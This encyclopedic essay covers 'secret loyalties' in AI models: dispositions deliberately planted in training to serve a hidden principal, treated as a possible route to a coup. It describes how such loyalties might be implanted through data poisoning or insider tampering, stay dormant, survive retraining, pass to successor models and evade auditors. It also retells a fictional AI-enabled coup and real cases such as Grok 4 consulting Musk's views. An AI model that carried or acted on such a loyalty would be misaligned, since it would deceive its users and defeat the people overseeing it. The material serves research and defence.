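# Secret loyalties in AI models as a dormant means of seizing power

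## The proposal and the background it needs

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Since 2025 a small group of researchers has warned that secret loyalties could give one person or a few people the means to take over a country. In the scenario they describe, someone with access to an AI developer's training process, such as an executive or a foreign intelligence service that has broken in, trains a model to serve them covertly. For months or years the model behaves as its users expect. Companies, ministries and armed forces come to rely on it, and it helps its developer build its successors. The loyalty stays dormant until the principal (the person, company or state to which the model is loyal) gives an order, or the model encounters a situation in which acting would serve the principal. The loyalty then takes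 effect wherever the model runs.

The vocabulary comes from espionage, but a loyal model need not feel anything towards its principal. It produces text, writes computer code and increasingly operates other software, and it does so in ways that favour the principal when the principal's interests are at stake. Whether anyone could create such a model, keep its loyalty hidden and benefit from it depends largely on how developers make and distribute models.

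### How developers build and distribute a model

A large language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Even a small model has more than a billion of them, and they determine how it behaves. Developers don't write the weights by hand but set them by training the model on examples. If a programmer plants a malicious instruction in ordinary software, a colleague can read that line of code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that poisoned training examples, by contrast, can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

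In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each position the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough of these corrections the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, but it will continue any text in any style.

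Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions well. Safety training is the part of this later training that aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. People or other models compare the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

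Developers keep training frontier models, the most capable of their time, after release. These models are "never really done training", according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, and developers publish new versions while people are using them. Each further round of training is another opportunity to implant a loyalty, but it may also remove one that is already there.

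A trained model's weights are stored in a file, which the developer loads onto many machines to serve millions of users. Conversations don't ordinarily change this file, so every copy keeps the same weights however long it has been in use. A secret loyalty added to the weights therefore reaches every copy through ordinary distribution, whereas a human conspiracy has to recruit its members one at a time and keep each of them quiet. The copies can act alike without contacting each other because each has the same response to a cue that nobody has given yet. This also helps defenders, since anyone who finds the loyalty in one copy has found it in all of them.

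### Three risk factors for a coup

The main early statement of the case is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies the strategic consequences of advanced AI. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out, and the regime that follows needs officials, police and workers. Any of these people can refuse, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard the reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. AI that could do these people's jobs would weaken that check, and they identify three resulting risk factors.

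One is open loyalty, which they call singular loyalty, in which AI systems visibly obey a single leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and get his way in a crisis before anyone has settled what the robots should do when an order conflicts with the law. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said that programming robot soldiers to do whatever the head of state instructs might be entirely legal under current US law.

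An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, though they also mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. They did not consider secret loyalties practical in 2025. Implanting one took a lot of skilled work, models could deceive only crudely, and an attempt on a prominent model would have been very hard to hide from colleagues. The three expect this to change for two reasons. More capable models could conceal a loyalty better, perhaps well enough to defeat auditors who have weaker AI or too little access to the model. And once AI systems do the research that produces new models, an executive could have them do all the work of implanting a loyalty, with few human employees left to notice.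 Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that detection methods will also improve.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use AI systems that outperform human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. This would give them an advantage even in a country whose army had not adopted AI. The paper estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system around the clock, assuming each copy needs no more computation than a human brain.

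These risk factors reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI systems doing research inside a company could follow an order to make the next models secretly loyal. In one example from the report, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, so they would insert secret loyalties if asked, which is unethical but may not be illegal. Exclusive access to the best models would help hide this work. A secretly loyal system could in turn do its best work for the principal and deliberately worse work for everyone else, or give the principal's opponents bad advice.

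Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate the combination with an invented story set in 2030. The US government gathers frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, under a Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. At the suggestion of an AI adviser that only he can access, he orders that all future systems be secretly loyal to him. Each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next, and no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect it. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks with the same secret loyalty. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

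This setting makes a conspiracy easier, because Reeves runs the only programme of its kind, has no human colleagues left and faces no inspector with comparable tools. The authors consider the danger significantly higher with a single frontier project, though still serious with several. A plotter in a company with rivals, a security department and thousands of staff would face more obstacles at almost every step.

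### The argument as seven premises

The reasoning behind the story, and behind the proposal in general, comes apart into seven claims:

1. Someone can implant a loyalty in a model, and the model will then favour the intended principal in the intended way.
2. The loyalty can lie dormant, leaving no sign in the model's behaviour until its activation, and it will seldom misfire by showing itself in the wrong situation.
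3. It survives retraining, including safety training and the updates that follow release.
4. It passes to successor models, the next ones that the developer trains, often with help from the current one.
5. It escapes detection by the developer, by outside auditors and by whoever monitors the model in use.
6. Models that carry it reach powerful institutions, such as governments and armed forces, in sufficient numbers to matter.
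7. Activation yields control, which the principal can hold against everyone who objects.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes a similar case with three conditions that must all hold at once. Training must produce the loyalty the principal wanted, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The longer list has the advantage of separating questions that need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a loyalty survives a round of fine-tuning, but to judge whether a government would lose command of its army, they have to reason from the history of coups and from guesses about how armies will use AI.

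The argument needs all seven of its premises, so moderate doubt about each one adds up to much more doubt about the whole. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all seven would hold a little under half of the time. At 70 percent each, they would all hold about one time in twelve. The assumption of independence is weak, though. A principal with far better AI than anybody else would find it easier to implant a loyalty, and auditors would be less able to find it, so the premises would tend to be true together. Some premises also make others less likely. A loyalty that responds only to a secret password is hard to discover, but it does nothing until somebody gets the password to the copies that matter.

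Some versions of the plot do not need the whole chain. If the doctored model is capable enough and already at work in the right places, the principal does not need successor models. A loyalty implanted late in training has less retraining to survive, although it is hard to say what counts as late when developers update models after release. On the whole, the chain helps defenders, because reliably breaking one necessary link is enough to stop the plot.

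### From a report on coups to a research topic

In the 2025 report, secret loyalties were one part of a political argument, and the evidence that they could exist was mainly laboratory "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide a behaviour until a cue appeared. Those experiments are relevant to whether a loyalty could stay dormant, but they provide little evidence about armies. Over the following year, work on the subject moved towards computer security and machine learning. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, listed ways an attacker might implant a loyalty, including tampering with training data and with the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

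Davidson took up data poisoning in January 2026 in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, which Forethought published as a rough research note. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to covertly change its behaviour. Davidson's possible attackers are an outside power with advanced hacking skills, an employee, an AI system with aims of its own, or some combination. In the scenarios that worry Davidson most, the poisoned model tampers with the development of later models until all of a company's most powerful systems share the loyalty, and those later systems take power. Davidson acknowledges in the LessWrong copy of the note that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had also drawn attention to the danger.

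The first experiment followed in May, when Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small, openly available models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and measured how often auditors could detect the loyalty. The same month, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave a general definition of secret loyalty in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* and made the case for treating it separately from open loyalty. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company writes into its published rules, but that a secret one is designed to evade all three and so requires technical defences. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, lists five lines of work, from building test models to finding out whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing its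 trigger, the cue that switches it on.

Banerjee and Aarne addressed the US government, proposing security standards that cover the whole life of a model and exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI developers' defences. They put somewhat less emphasis on a coup. They open with an imagined Chinese operation that poisons a coding assistant so that it plants flaws in American software. The attackers use those flaws to break into banks, military systems and infrastructure, but do not try to govern the country. In these later papers, the principal may as easily be a state or a company as an ambitious executive, and seizing power is one of several uses of a secret loyalty.

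The writers have also revised how capable they think AI must be before the danger becomes serious. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar tied all three risk factors to systems "much more advanced" than those of 2025, ones that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In his January note, Davidson set a lower threshold. He argued that attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyalty implanted then could be passed on to every stronger system that follows. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models still lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they think this may soon change.

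In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that people still set the company's research priorities and decided which systems to deploy. By November, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

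## What counts as a secret loyalty

These forecasts concern the most ambitious version of the idea, a model that can scheme on someone's behalf without supervision. The term also covers much cruder models, and some systems that look like examples may not qualify. Other writers have mostly used the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which Kwon and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Under this definition, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and nobody has disclosed this to the operators who build products on it, the auditors who test it or the people who use it.

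### Intention, principal and disclosure

The requirement of intention excludes habits that a model picks up by accident, but the model may contain no evidence of what people intended. Two models could have exactly the same weights, one through sabotage and the other through a careless choice of training examples, and only the sabotaged one would count as secretly loyal. An auditor would need logs, training data and messages between staff to tell them apart. Kwon and colleagues do not always state the requirement of intention. They include the words "intentionally caused" in their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, but in the abstract of the conference paper they describe a secretly loyal model simply as one whose outputs or actions advance an actor's interests without disclosure.

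The principal has to be somebody in particular. A model that leans towards free trade has no principal, even though exporters may profit from its slant. The definition sets no minimum for the harm done, so the principal can be someone who only wants to sell more goods. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *AI loyalty* that many AI systems have built-in conflicts of interest that subtly benefit their creators or funders at the users' expense. They used "loyalty" for the opposite quality, calling a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise such conflicts, make them transparent and put the user first. Suppose a retailer quietly trains its shopping assistant to steer customers towards the retailer's own brands. The retailer does this on purpose and benefits from it, and the customers do not know, so the assistant meets all of Kwon and colleagues' conditions, although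 few people would put it in the same class as a plot against the state.

Definitions of secret loyalty differ on who must be unaware of it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* requires the model to serve its principal in a way concealed from "other legitimate actors, including the AI developer". Both definitions cover an executive who hides the loyalty from colleagues. They may disagree about a company whose whole leadership decides to make its model favour the company in dealings with regulators. Kwon and colleagues would count that as secret because auditors and users do not know, but it may not meet the other definition because the developer does. Neither definition settles how much disclosure is enough. For example, a developer might publish a rule that its model follows company instructions without disclosing that one person writes them.

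Lamerton and Roger chose a narrower definition that they could measure in their experiment. They compare how often the original model and the trained model favour politician A in conversations of a certain kind. The loyalty is the increase from the original to the trained model, and it must appear only when a private condition holds, for example when the user has shown extremist sympathies. They also require that someone installed the loyalty before release, that the model does not reveal it, and that it is harmful once active. A laboratory can estimate this increase, but an outside auditor may have no clean original to compare with. The definition also leaves out a model that favours A all the time.

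A model can count as secretly loyal even if it remembers nothing between conversations, because its weights, and any favouritism they produce, stay the same. In a comment under *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, one reader objected that applications built on language models lack the continuity that humans have, which makes the concept of loyalty hard to apply. A person stays loyal through memory, habit and fear of being found out. A model may begin every conversation with none of these, but the definition does not require them.

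### Ways of serving a principal

Kwon and colleagues' short definition leaves open what it means to advance someone's interests. One reading is that the model obeys the principal's orders, including orders it would refuse from anyone else, and does nothing unusual until one arrives. The model needs a way to recognise the principal, such as a password or a fact that only the principal knows, and anyone who can imitate the principal can command it. If the principal cannot give orders when the crisis comes, for example because the police have arrested them, the copies of the model will do nothing unusual.

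A model could instead serve the principal's values, working out what the principal wants and pursuing it without instructions, in conversations the principal never hears about. If the principal is a well-known politician, the pretraining data already includes speeches, interviews and biographies that the model can draw on. But a person's aims change and sometimes conflict, and a model that learned a minister's aims in 2026 might still be pursuing them after the minister had changed sides. The difference from obedience matters most when the principal calls off the plot. An obedient model would stop, but a model that serves the principal's values might judge that success is still in the principal's interest and carry on.

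A secret loyalty could also consist only of uneven treatment. The model might work harder for its principal, and might also give the principal's claims more weight than the evidence justifies or drop its usual restrictions when it recognises who is asking. No single answer would have to be false or harmful, so people could only detect the favouritism by giving the model the same task under several names and comparing the results.

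It may also be unclear who the principal is. A model loyal to "the president" would behave the same as a model loyal to the particular person in office until a newly elected president took over, when only the first would transfer its loyalty. If a model is loyal to a company and the board dismisses a chief executive who refuses to leave, the model has to determine who speaks for the company.

Developers of ordinary commercial agents openly work on some of the same problems. *Loyal Agents* (2026) is about training agents to protect the people they act for against opponents who have different information and try to exploit what the agent reveals. It treats loyalty as a relationship in which the model must judge whose interests it represents and who has authority to see which information. A bargaining agent needs this judgement to do its job, and a secretly loyal model would use it on behalf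 of someone unknown to the customer.

*Loyal Agents* also helps with a gap in Kwon and colleagues' wording. If loyalty means that a model's actions advance the principal's interests, it is unclear whether a model that tries to help and fails counts as loyal. *Loyal Agents* scores each disclosure rather than the result of the whole negotiation, because the result also depends on what the opponent does. By the same reasoning, an auditor would do better to check whether a model's choices tend to favor the principal than whether the principal benefited.

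### Activation breadth and action breadth

Secretly loyal models can differ in when they act and in how freely they choose what to do, which Kwon and colleagues call activation breadth and action breadth. A model may act only on a narrow cue that the attacker fixed in advance, or it may continuously assess whether the situation suits the principal. It may have one prescribed action, or it may use its own judgement to choose whatever would serve the principal best.

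Suppose a foreign intelligence service has tampered with a coding assistant that a defence ministry uses. There are four extreme versions:

- Narrow activation and narrow action: the assistant writes normal code until a certain string appears in a file, and then inserts one particular security flaw.
- Narrow activation and broad action: the same string sets the assistant working for the service, but the assistant chooses how. It might copy documents, weaken a login check or mislead the engineer who is looking for the leak.
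- Broad activation and narrow action: there is no string. The assistant considers the value of every project to the service, and when it finds a worthwhile one it always plants the same kind of flaw.
- Broad activation and broad action: the assistant looks for opportunities all the time and uses whatever means suits each one, which may include doing nothing suspicious for a year.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* reproduces a diagram of this space in which existing research covers only a part. The post mainly concerns loyalties at the broad end of at least one dimension. Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought similarly separates a loyalty that a model pursues all the time, with its full strategic awareness, from one that a password activates. In both cases the model pursues a hidden goal once it is active, so the password limits when the model acts on its loyalty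 but not which actions it can choose.

Lamerton and Roger had earlier used a single spectrum, with backdoors at one end, general secret loyalties at the other and their own test models in between. On this spectrum, a backdoor becomes a kind of loyalty as the behaviour appears in more circumstances. That works for many cases, but the spectrum has no obvious place for a loyalty that needs one exact password and then allows the model to do anything. Other researchers have since adopted the two dimensions. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, a later LessWrong post about models like Lamerton and Roger's, uses them to classify both backdoors and narrow loyalties.

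### Backdoors, open loyalty and accidental goals

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker fixes the model's response during training. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage its target. With a secret loyalty, the attacker gives the model a goal and the model works out how to pursue it. A loyal drone would need no marker, because it would judge for itself which attacks would hurt its principal. It would have to know who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and weigh the risk of exposure.

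Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack may be identical. The same poisoned data that gives a present-day model a crude bias might give a more capable one a disposition to scheme. If they are right, an attacker who tried to plant a simple backdoor could end up with a model that acts more like an agent, and defenders could not tell from the method alone which to expect. Their terms are also narrower than Kwon and colleagues'. They reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme without needing a specific trigger, so it is unclear where Davidson's password-activated loyalty fits.

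The border between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is blurred even in principle. A model could respond to a cue by writing in its private reasoning that it should now help a certain general, and then act on that. This begins as a fixed response and continues as the pursuit of a goal. The categories should probably be allowed to overlap, because "backdoor" describes how a hidden behaviour is triggered and "secret loyalty" describes whom it serves. A coding assistant that plants one flaw on one cue then has both, if the flaw is there to benefit a particular actor.

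Open loyalty differs from secret loyalty only in disclosure, which gives courts, legislators and voters a chance to object before a crisis. A company can also be open about a model's politics. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported for Fox News that in March 2026 Elon Musk and his company were promoting a new version of the chatbot Grok as the least "politically correct" on the market. Customers who dislike that can use something else, a choice they would not have if the company had introduced the same slant secretly.

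A model can also acquire a hidden goal by accident. It helps to separate the origin of a goal from its content:

| | Loyalty to a principal | Another goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserted** | An employee alters fine-tuning examples so that the model favours that employee | An extremist group plants texts in public data so that the model spreads its beliefs |
| **Accidental** | Training happens to reward agreement with the company's founder, and the model learns to defer to the founder | Fine-tuning on insecure code leaves the model hostile to people in general |

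Only the top left cell contains secret loyalties as Kwon and colleagues' summary uses the term. Experiments have produced the hostile model in the bottom right, a result known as emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that didn't mention values, and the models then gave answers that endorsed violence and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

The origin matters because somebody had to insert the loyalty by changing the data, the weights or the model's instructions. This may leave traces, and that person risks their career and perhaps their liberty. But they can also study the developer's tests and prepare the model to pass them, and nobody does this when a flaw arises by accident in training. The content matters because a loyal model can get help from the person it serves, its principal, who may command money, an office or troops. Auditors also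 have something definite to look for, since they can test whether a model favours a named person. Kwon and colleagues regard this as a defensive advantage over emergent misalignment. The principal presumably also wants to live in the world that results, which rules out some of the more extreme things that a model with an alien goal might do.

Some cases do not fit in one cell. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who wants a model to nudge conversations about sanctions and nuclear policy in favour of the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, but ends up with a model that supports authoritarian governments in general. The attacker inserted a goal on purpose, but it was the wrong one. The post finds little evidence so far that such failures will be a serious obstacle. A loyalty could also begin by accident and be kept on purpose. Suppose a founder discovers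 that the company's model defers to the founder's opinions, tells nobody and stops the engineers from correcting it. Users are then in the same position as if the loyalty had been planted, but it is unclear whether the definition covers this case.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known real example is Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that the model looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with a question about colonising Mars. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the full steps the model took when he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok 4 searched the web for Musk's position, then the social network X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel".

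Grok did not always search for Musk's views. For another user, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it ran general searches and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that subjects such as abortion, immigration and the First Amendment also led the model to look up Musk's views, but a question about the best type of mango did not.

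The evidence suggests that Grok 4's behaviour does not meet the condition of intention. Willison read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and found no mention of Musk's views. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, and Grok repeated the prompt to anyone who asked. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and inferred from this whose opinion to consult. On 15 July, xAI similarly said that Grok 4 had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. The company had an obvious interest in this account, and it had not published a system card, which usually describes a model's training and testing, so outsiders could not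 check whether training had encouraged the habit. Still, an accident explains the inconsistent behaviour better than a plan does.

The episode only partly meets the condition of non-disclosure. xAI had told nobody about the searches, and Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who listed them among the model's undocumented behaviours, but the model did nothing to hide them. Its visible reasoning, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, included the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Musk is a specific person who might benefit, although it is debatable whether he gains much when a chatbot repeats his opinions. Kwon and colleagues mention the episode in their abstract, where the definition does not require intention. Under the fuller definition, it belongs in the table's bottom left cell as an accidental loyalty.

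Deliberate changes to Grok raise the opposite problem, because the intention is clear but the principal is not. *The New York Times* put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of the chatbot. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July 2025, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Musk had said publicly that Grok was too "woke" and that a fix was under way, so the change was not exactly secret. A political outlook is also not an actor, even when it matches the owner's. An incident in February 2025 comes closer to the definition. An unapproved change to Grok's instructions briefly kept it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee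 after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025).

Statistics about a model's answers cannot settle whether it has a secret loyalty. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked models to name one candidate in nearly 500 American election races. Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time, according to Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). If a lopsided result proved a secret loyalty, OpenAI's model would be the more suspicious of the two. The study used the interface for software developers and demanded a definite choice, which the ordinary apps declined to give. Without web access Grok refused in 27 cases out of 30, so much of its preference seems to have come from its choice of sources.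 The researchers also found extra instructions that users could not see in some of Grok's requests. Deciding whether Grok had a secret loyalty would require finding out who wrote those instructions and why.

### Chinese models and state positions

Some Chinese models repeat their government's positions on subjects such as Taiwan. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) asked four leading models to rate world leaders, then tested whether their favouritism also made them more likely to believe misinformation. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, which simple loyalty to Beijing would not explain. The researchers discuss a conflict between bias in the training data and the guardrails that developers add afterwards. By the table's definition, a preference learned from a large body of Chinese text is accidental, while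 a guardrail is deliberate.

A guardrail of this kind also has a possible principal, the Chinese state or its ruling party. But where the state openly demands such answers, the orientation is hardly a secret, even if the developer doesn't tell customers abroad. A foreign user who doesn't know about the demand is still in the position the definition describes. Banerjee and Aarne treat systematic political bias, such as sentiment in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, as the least worrying way to subvert a model. It appears consistently, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. They add that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

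Security researchers have also reported that a Chinese model writes weaker code when a request mentions a subject that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This would be more serious, because the programmer has no reason to suspect that the subject affects the quality of the code. The state's hackers could exploit the flaws if they knew where to look. But a careful attacker seems unlikely to tie the flaws to politically sensitive words, which foreign testers are likely to try first. The weaker code might instead be a side effect of training the model to react badly to certain subjects, much as training on insecure code made other models hostile. The behaviour is undisclosed and disadvantages particular people, but without evidence of intent there is no way to tell whether it is a loyalty.

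### Lawful overrides and passwords

Suppose a government lawfully asks a developer to build in an override that makes the model obey a security agency in an emergency, and requires the developer to keep it secret. The override is intentional, favours a specific actor, and is unknown to users and auditors, so it is a secret loyalty by Kwon and colleagues' definition, even though the request was lawful. The answer is less certain under the test in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, because the developer is a legitimate actor and knows about the override, but a parliament or court that doesn't know may also be a legitimate actor. Banerjee and Aarne's standard of integrity is stricter, since it excludes any "secret or unauthorized" modification that could compromise a model's behaviour, and a lawful modification can still be secret.

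The case matters because an override remains after the government that asked for it has left office, and a later leader could use it against opponents without tampering with any model. It is less clear whether more limited overrides count as secret loyalties. If the agency can only shut the model down, the model does not work for the agency in any ordinary sense, but being able to switch off an opponent's systems at a critical moment would be a great advantage.

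A password that removes a model's safeguards does not seem to count as a secret loyalty, because the model isn't loyal to any particular principal. It follows the instructions of anyone who enters the password, whether they planted it or stole it. Davidson distinguishes this attack from both kinds of secret loyalty and finds it much less worrying, though possibly much harder to defend against. It could still lead to a secret loyalty, since an insider might use the unrestricted model to implant one in its successors, or use the password to take over the AI monitors that would otherwise report the attempt.

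Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, discuss hidden behaviours that developers install for protection, such as a model that releases privileged knowledge only to users with the right credential. Other researchers had called these "positive backdoors". Li and Kim prefer the neutral term "secret alignment", and argue for presuming such protections insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise. A credential of this kind can serve every authorised user equally, in which case the hidden behaviour favours no particular party.

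The answer changes if only one person has the password. In practice, the model then obeys that person where it refuses everyone else, and obedience to orders is the simplest form of loyalty. Its weights contain no reference to the person, so a search for favouritism towards named individuals would find nothing. Kwon and colleagues' definition does not specify whether the principal has to be represented in the model or only has to hold the password.

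## Who could implant one, and what access it would take

To give a model a secret loyalty, someone has to alter its training data, its training code, its finished weights or the instructions it receives in use. A frontier developer controls most of these and limits which employees can touch them. It has much less control over the public text it collects for pretraining, and once it publishes a model's weights, it has no control over other people's copies. Whoever makes the change may not be the principal. A researcher could do it for a foreign government, or an AI system could do it for the executive who commands it.

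Banerjee and Aarne compare possible attackers by motive, skill, access and what they stand to lose. They put executives and ordinary staff in one group, although the two differ a good deal, and they have no separate entry for someone who alters a published model. With those changes there are six main candidates:

| Candidate | Access | Motive | Skill | Cost if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chief executive** | Can demand access to almost anything in the company | Personal power, or fear of what others would do with the technology | Little, if staff or AI systems do the work | Prosecution and loss of the company, unless the executive can steer the inquiry |
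| **Lone researcher** | Works directly on training data and weights, often for only part of the process | Ideology, a grievance, money | High | Dismissal and prosecution |
| **Foreign state** | Hacking, or a recruited employee | Military and economic advantage | Very high | Diplomatic costs, sanctions |
| **Outsider who poisons public data** | None inside the company | A political cause, or curiosity | Moderate | Prosecution; for a terrorist group, military retaliation |
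| **Downstream party who alters an open-weight model** | Complete, but only to their own copy | Theft, or spying on whoever uses the copy | Moderate to high | Prosecution, if anyone traces the change |
| **Misaligned AI** | Already works inside the company | Aims that it picked up in training | Depends on the model | Retraining or withdrawal |

Banerjee and Aarne do not expect much from ordinary criminals, because ransomware or stealing the weights would pay better for less work.

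### Company leaders and foreign states

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, ranks insiders as the most significant threat, especially senior executives. An executive may already have the permissions needed to implant a loyalty and can demand them if not. For instance, a chief executive could ask for an unmonitored model without the usual safeguards, claiming that monitoring wastes time or creates legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls and may influence the internal review of their own conduct. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings about unaccountable leaders.

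Writing alone, Banerjee has since named company leadership and states as the attackers to worry about most, partly because senior leaders will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. As a company automates its research, fewer people have access to the training systems, and leaders are among those who keep it. This fits what the companies have disclosed so far. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says that AI agents do most of the work, but chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

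In *AI Integrity*, however, Banerjee and Aarne judged states the most likely attackers and insiders only moderately likely. The two reports disagree mostly because they cover different subjects. *AI Integrity* covers every kind of tampering, including sabotage that only makes a model worse. A rival state has obvious reasons to sabotage American systems in this way. The Forethought report is about who might take over their own country. An executive who did so would already live there and probably have contacts in the government, whereas a foreign state would have to rule a population that regarded it as an enemy.

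The weakest part of the case against executives is motive. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario that begins in 2027, the chief executive of a fictional company is power-hungry and seizes the opportunity when it comes. The scenario openly presents this as an assumption and leaves readers to decide "how dubious" it is. The executive founded the company with grand hopes for humanity and then began to fear losing control. A fear like that may be a more realistic motive than plain ambition, since a leader could sincerely believe that rivals or generals would use the technology worse.

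States have the motive and the money. Banerjee and Aarne, adapting a scale from the research organisation RAND, describe a standard operation by a capable intelligence service as about 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. For a top priority, the strongest states could assign 1,000 people for several years and spend close to $1 billion. But the attackers have to break into the company and alter a model in training so that it behaves as they intend, and few teams are expert at both. A state could avoid the break-in by recruiting an employee. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the frontier companies by the time AI automates AI research.

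A researcher acting alone already has access and is less publicly visible than an executive. But Banerjee thinks implanting a loyalty will probably be too difficult for one person without a lot of help from AI. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is harder than planting a simple backdoor. The law is also unclear in some cases. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as the two know, no court has decided whether it covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them.

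### Poisoned training data

An outsider can poison public text without any access to the developer, and may not need to poison much of it. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included malicious documents. Banerjee and Aarne report that about 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. The backdoor was simple and made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

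Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much developers' data filters would help. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. If a filter removed 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, for enough to get through. That is a lot of text for one person to place, but it is less than 0.0003 percent of the 100 trillion tokens that a frontier model with five trillion weights might train on. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would still be enough in a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also concerns an attack that makes a model produce gibberish, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned public text could produce a sophisticated loyalty at all. The attacker cannot tell whether the developer will collect the text or what effect it will have after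 months of further training.

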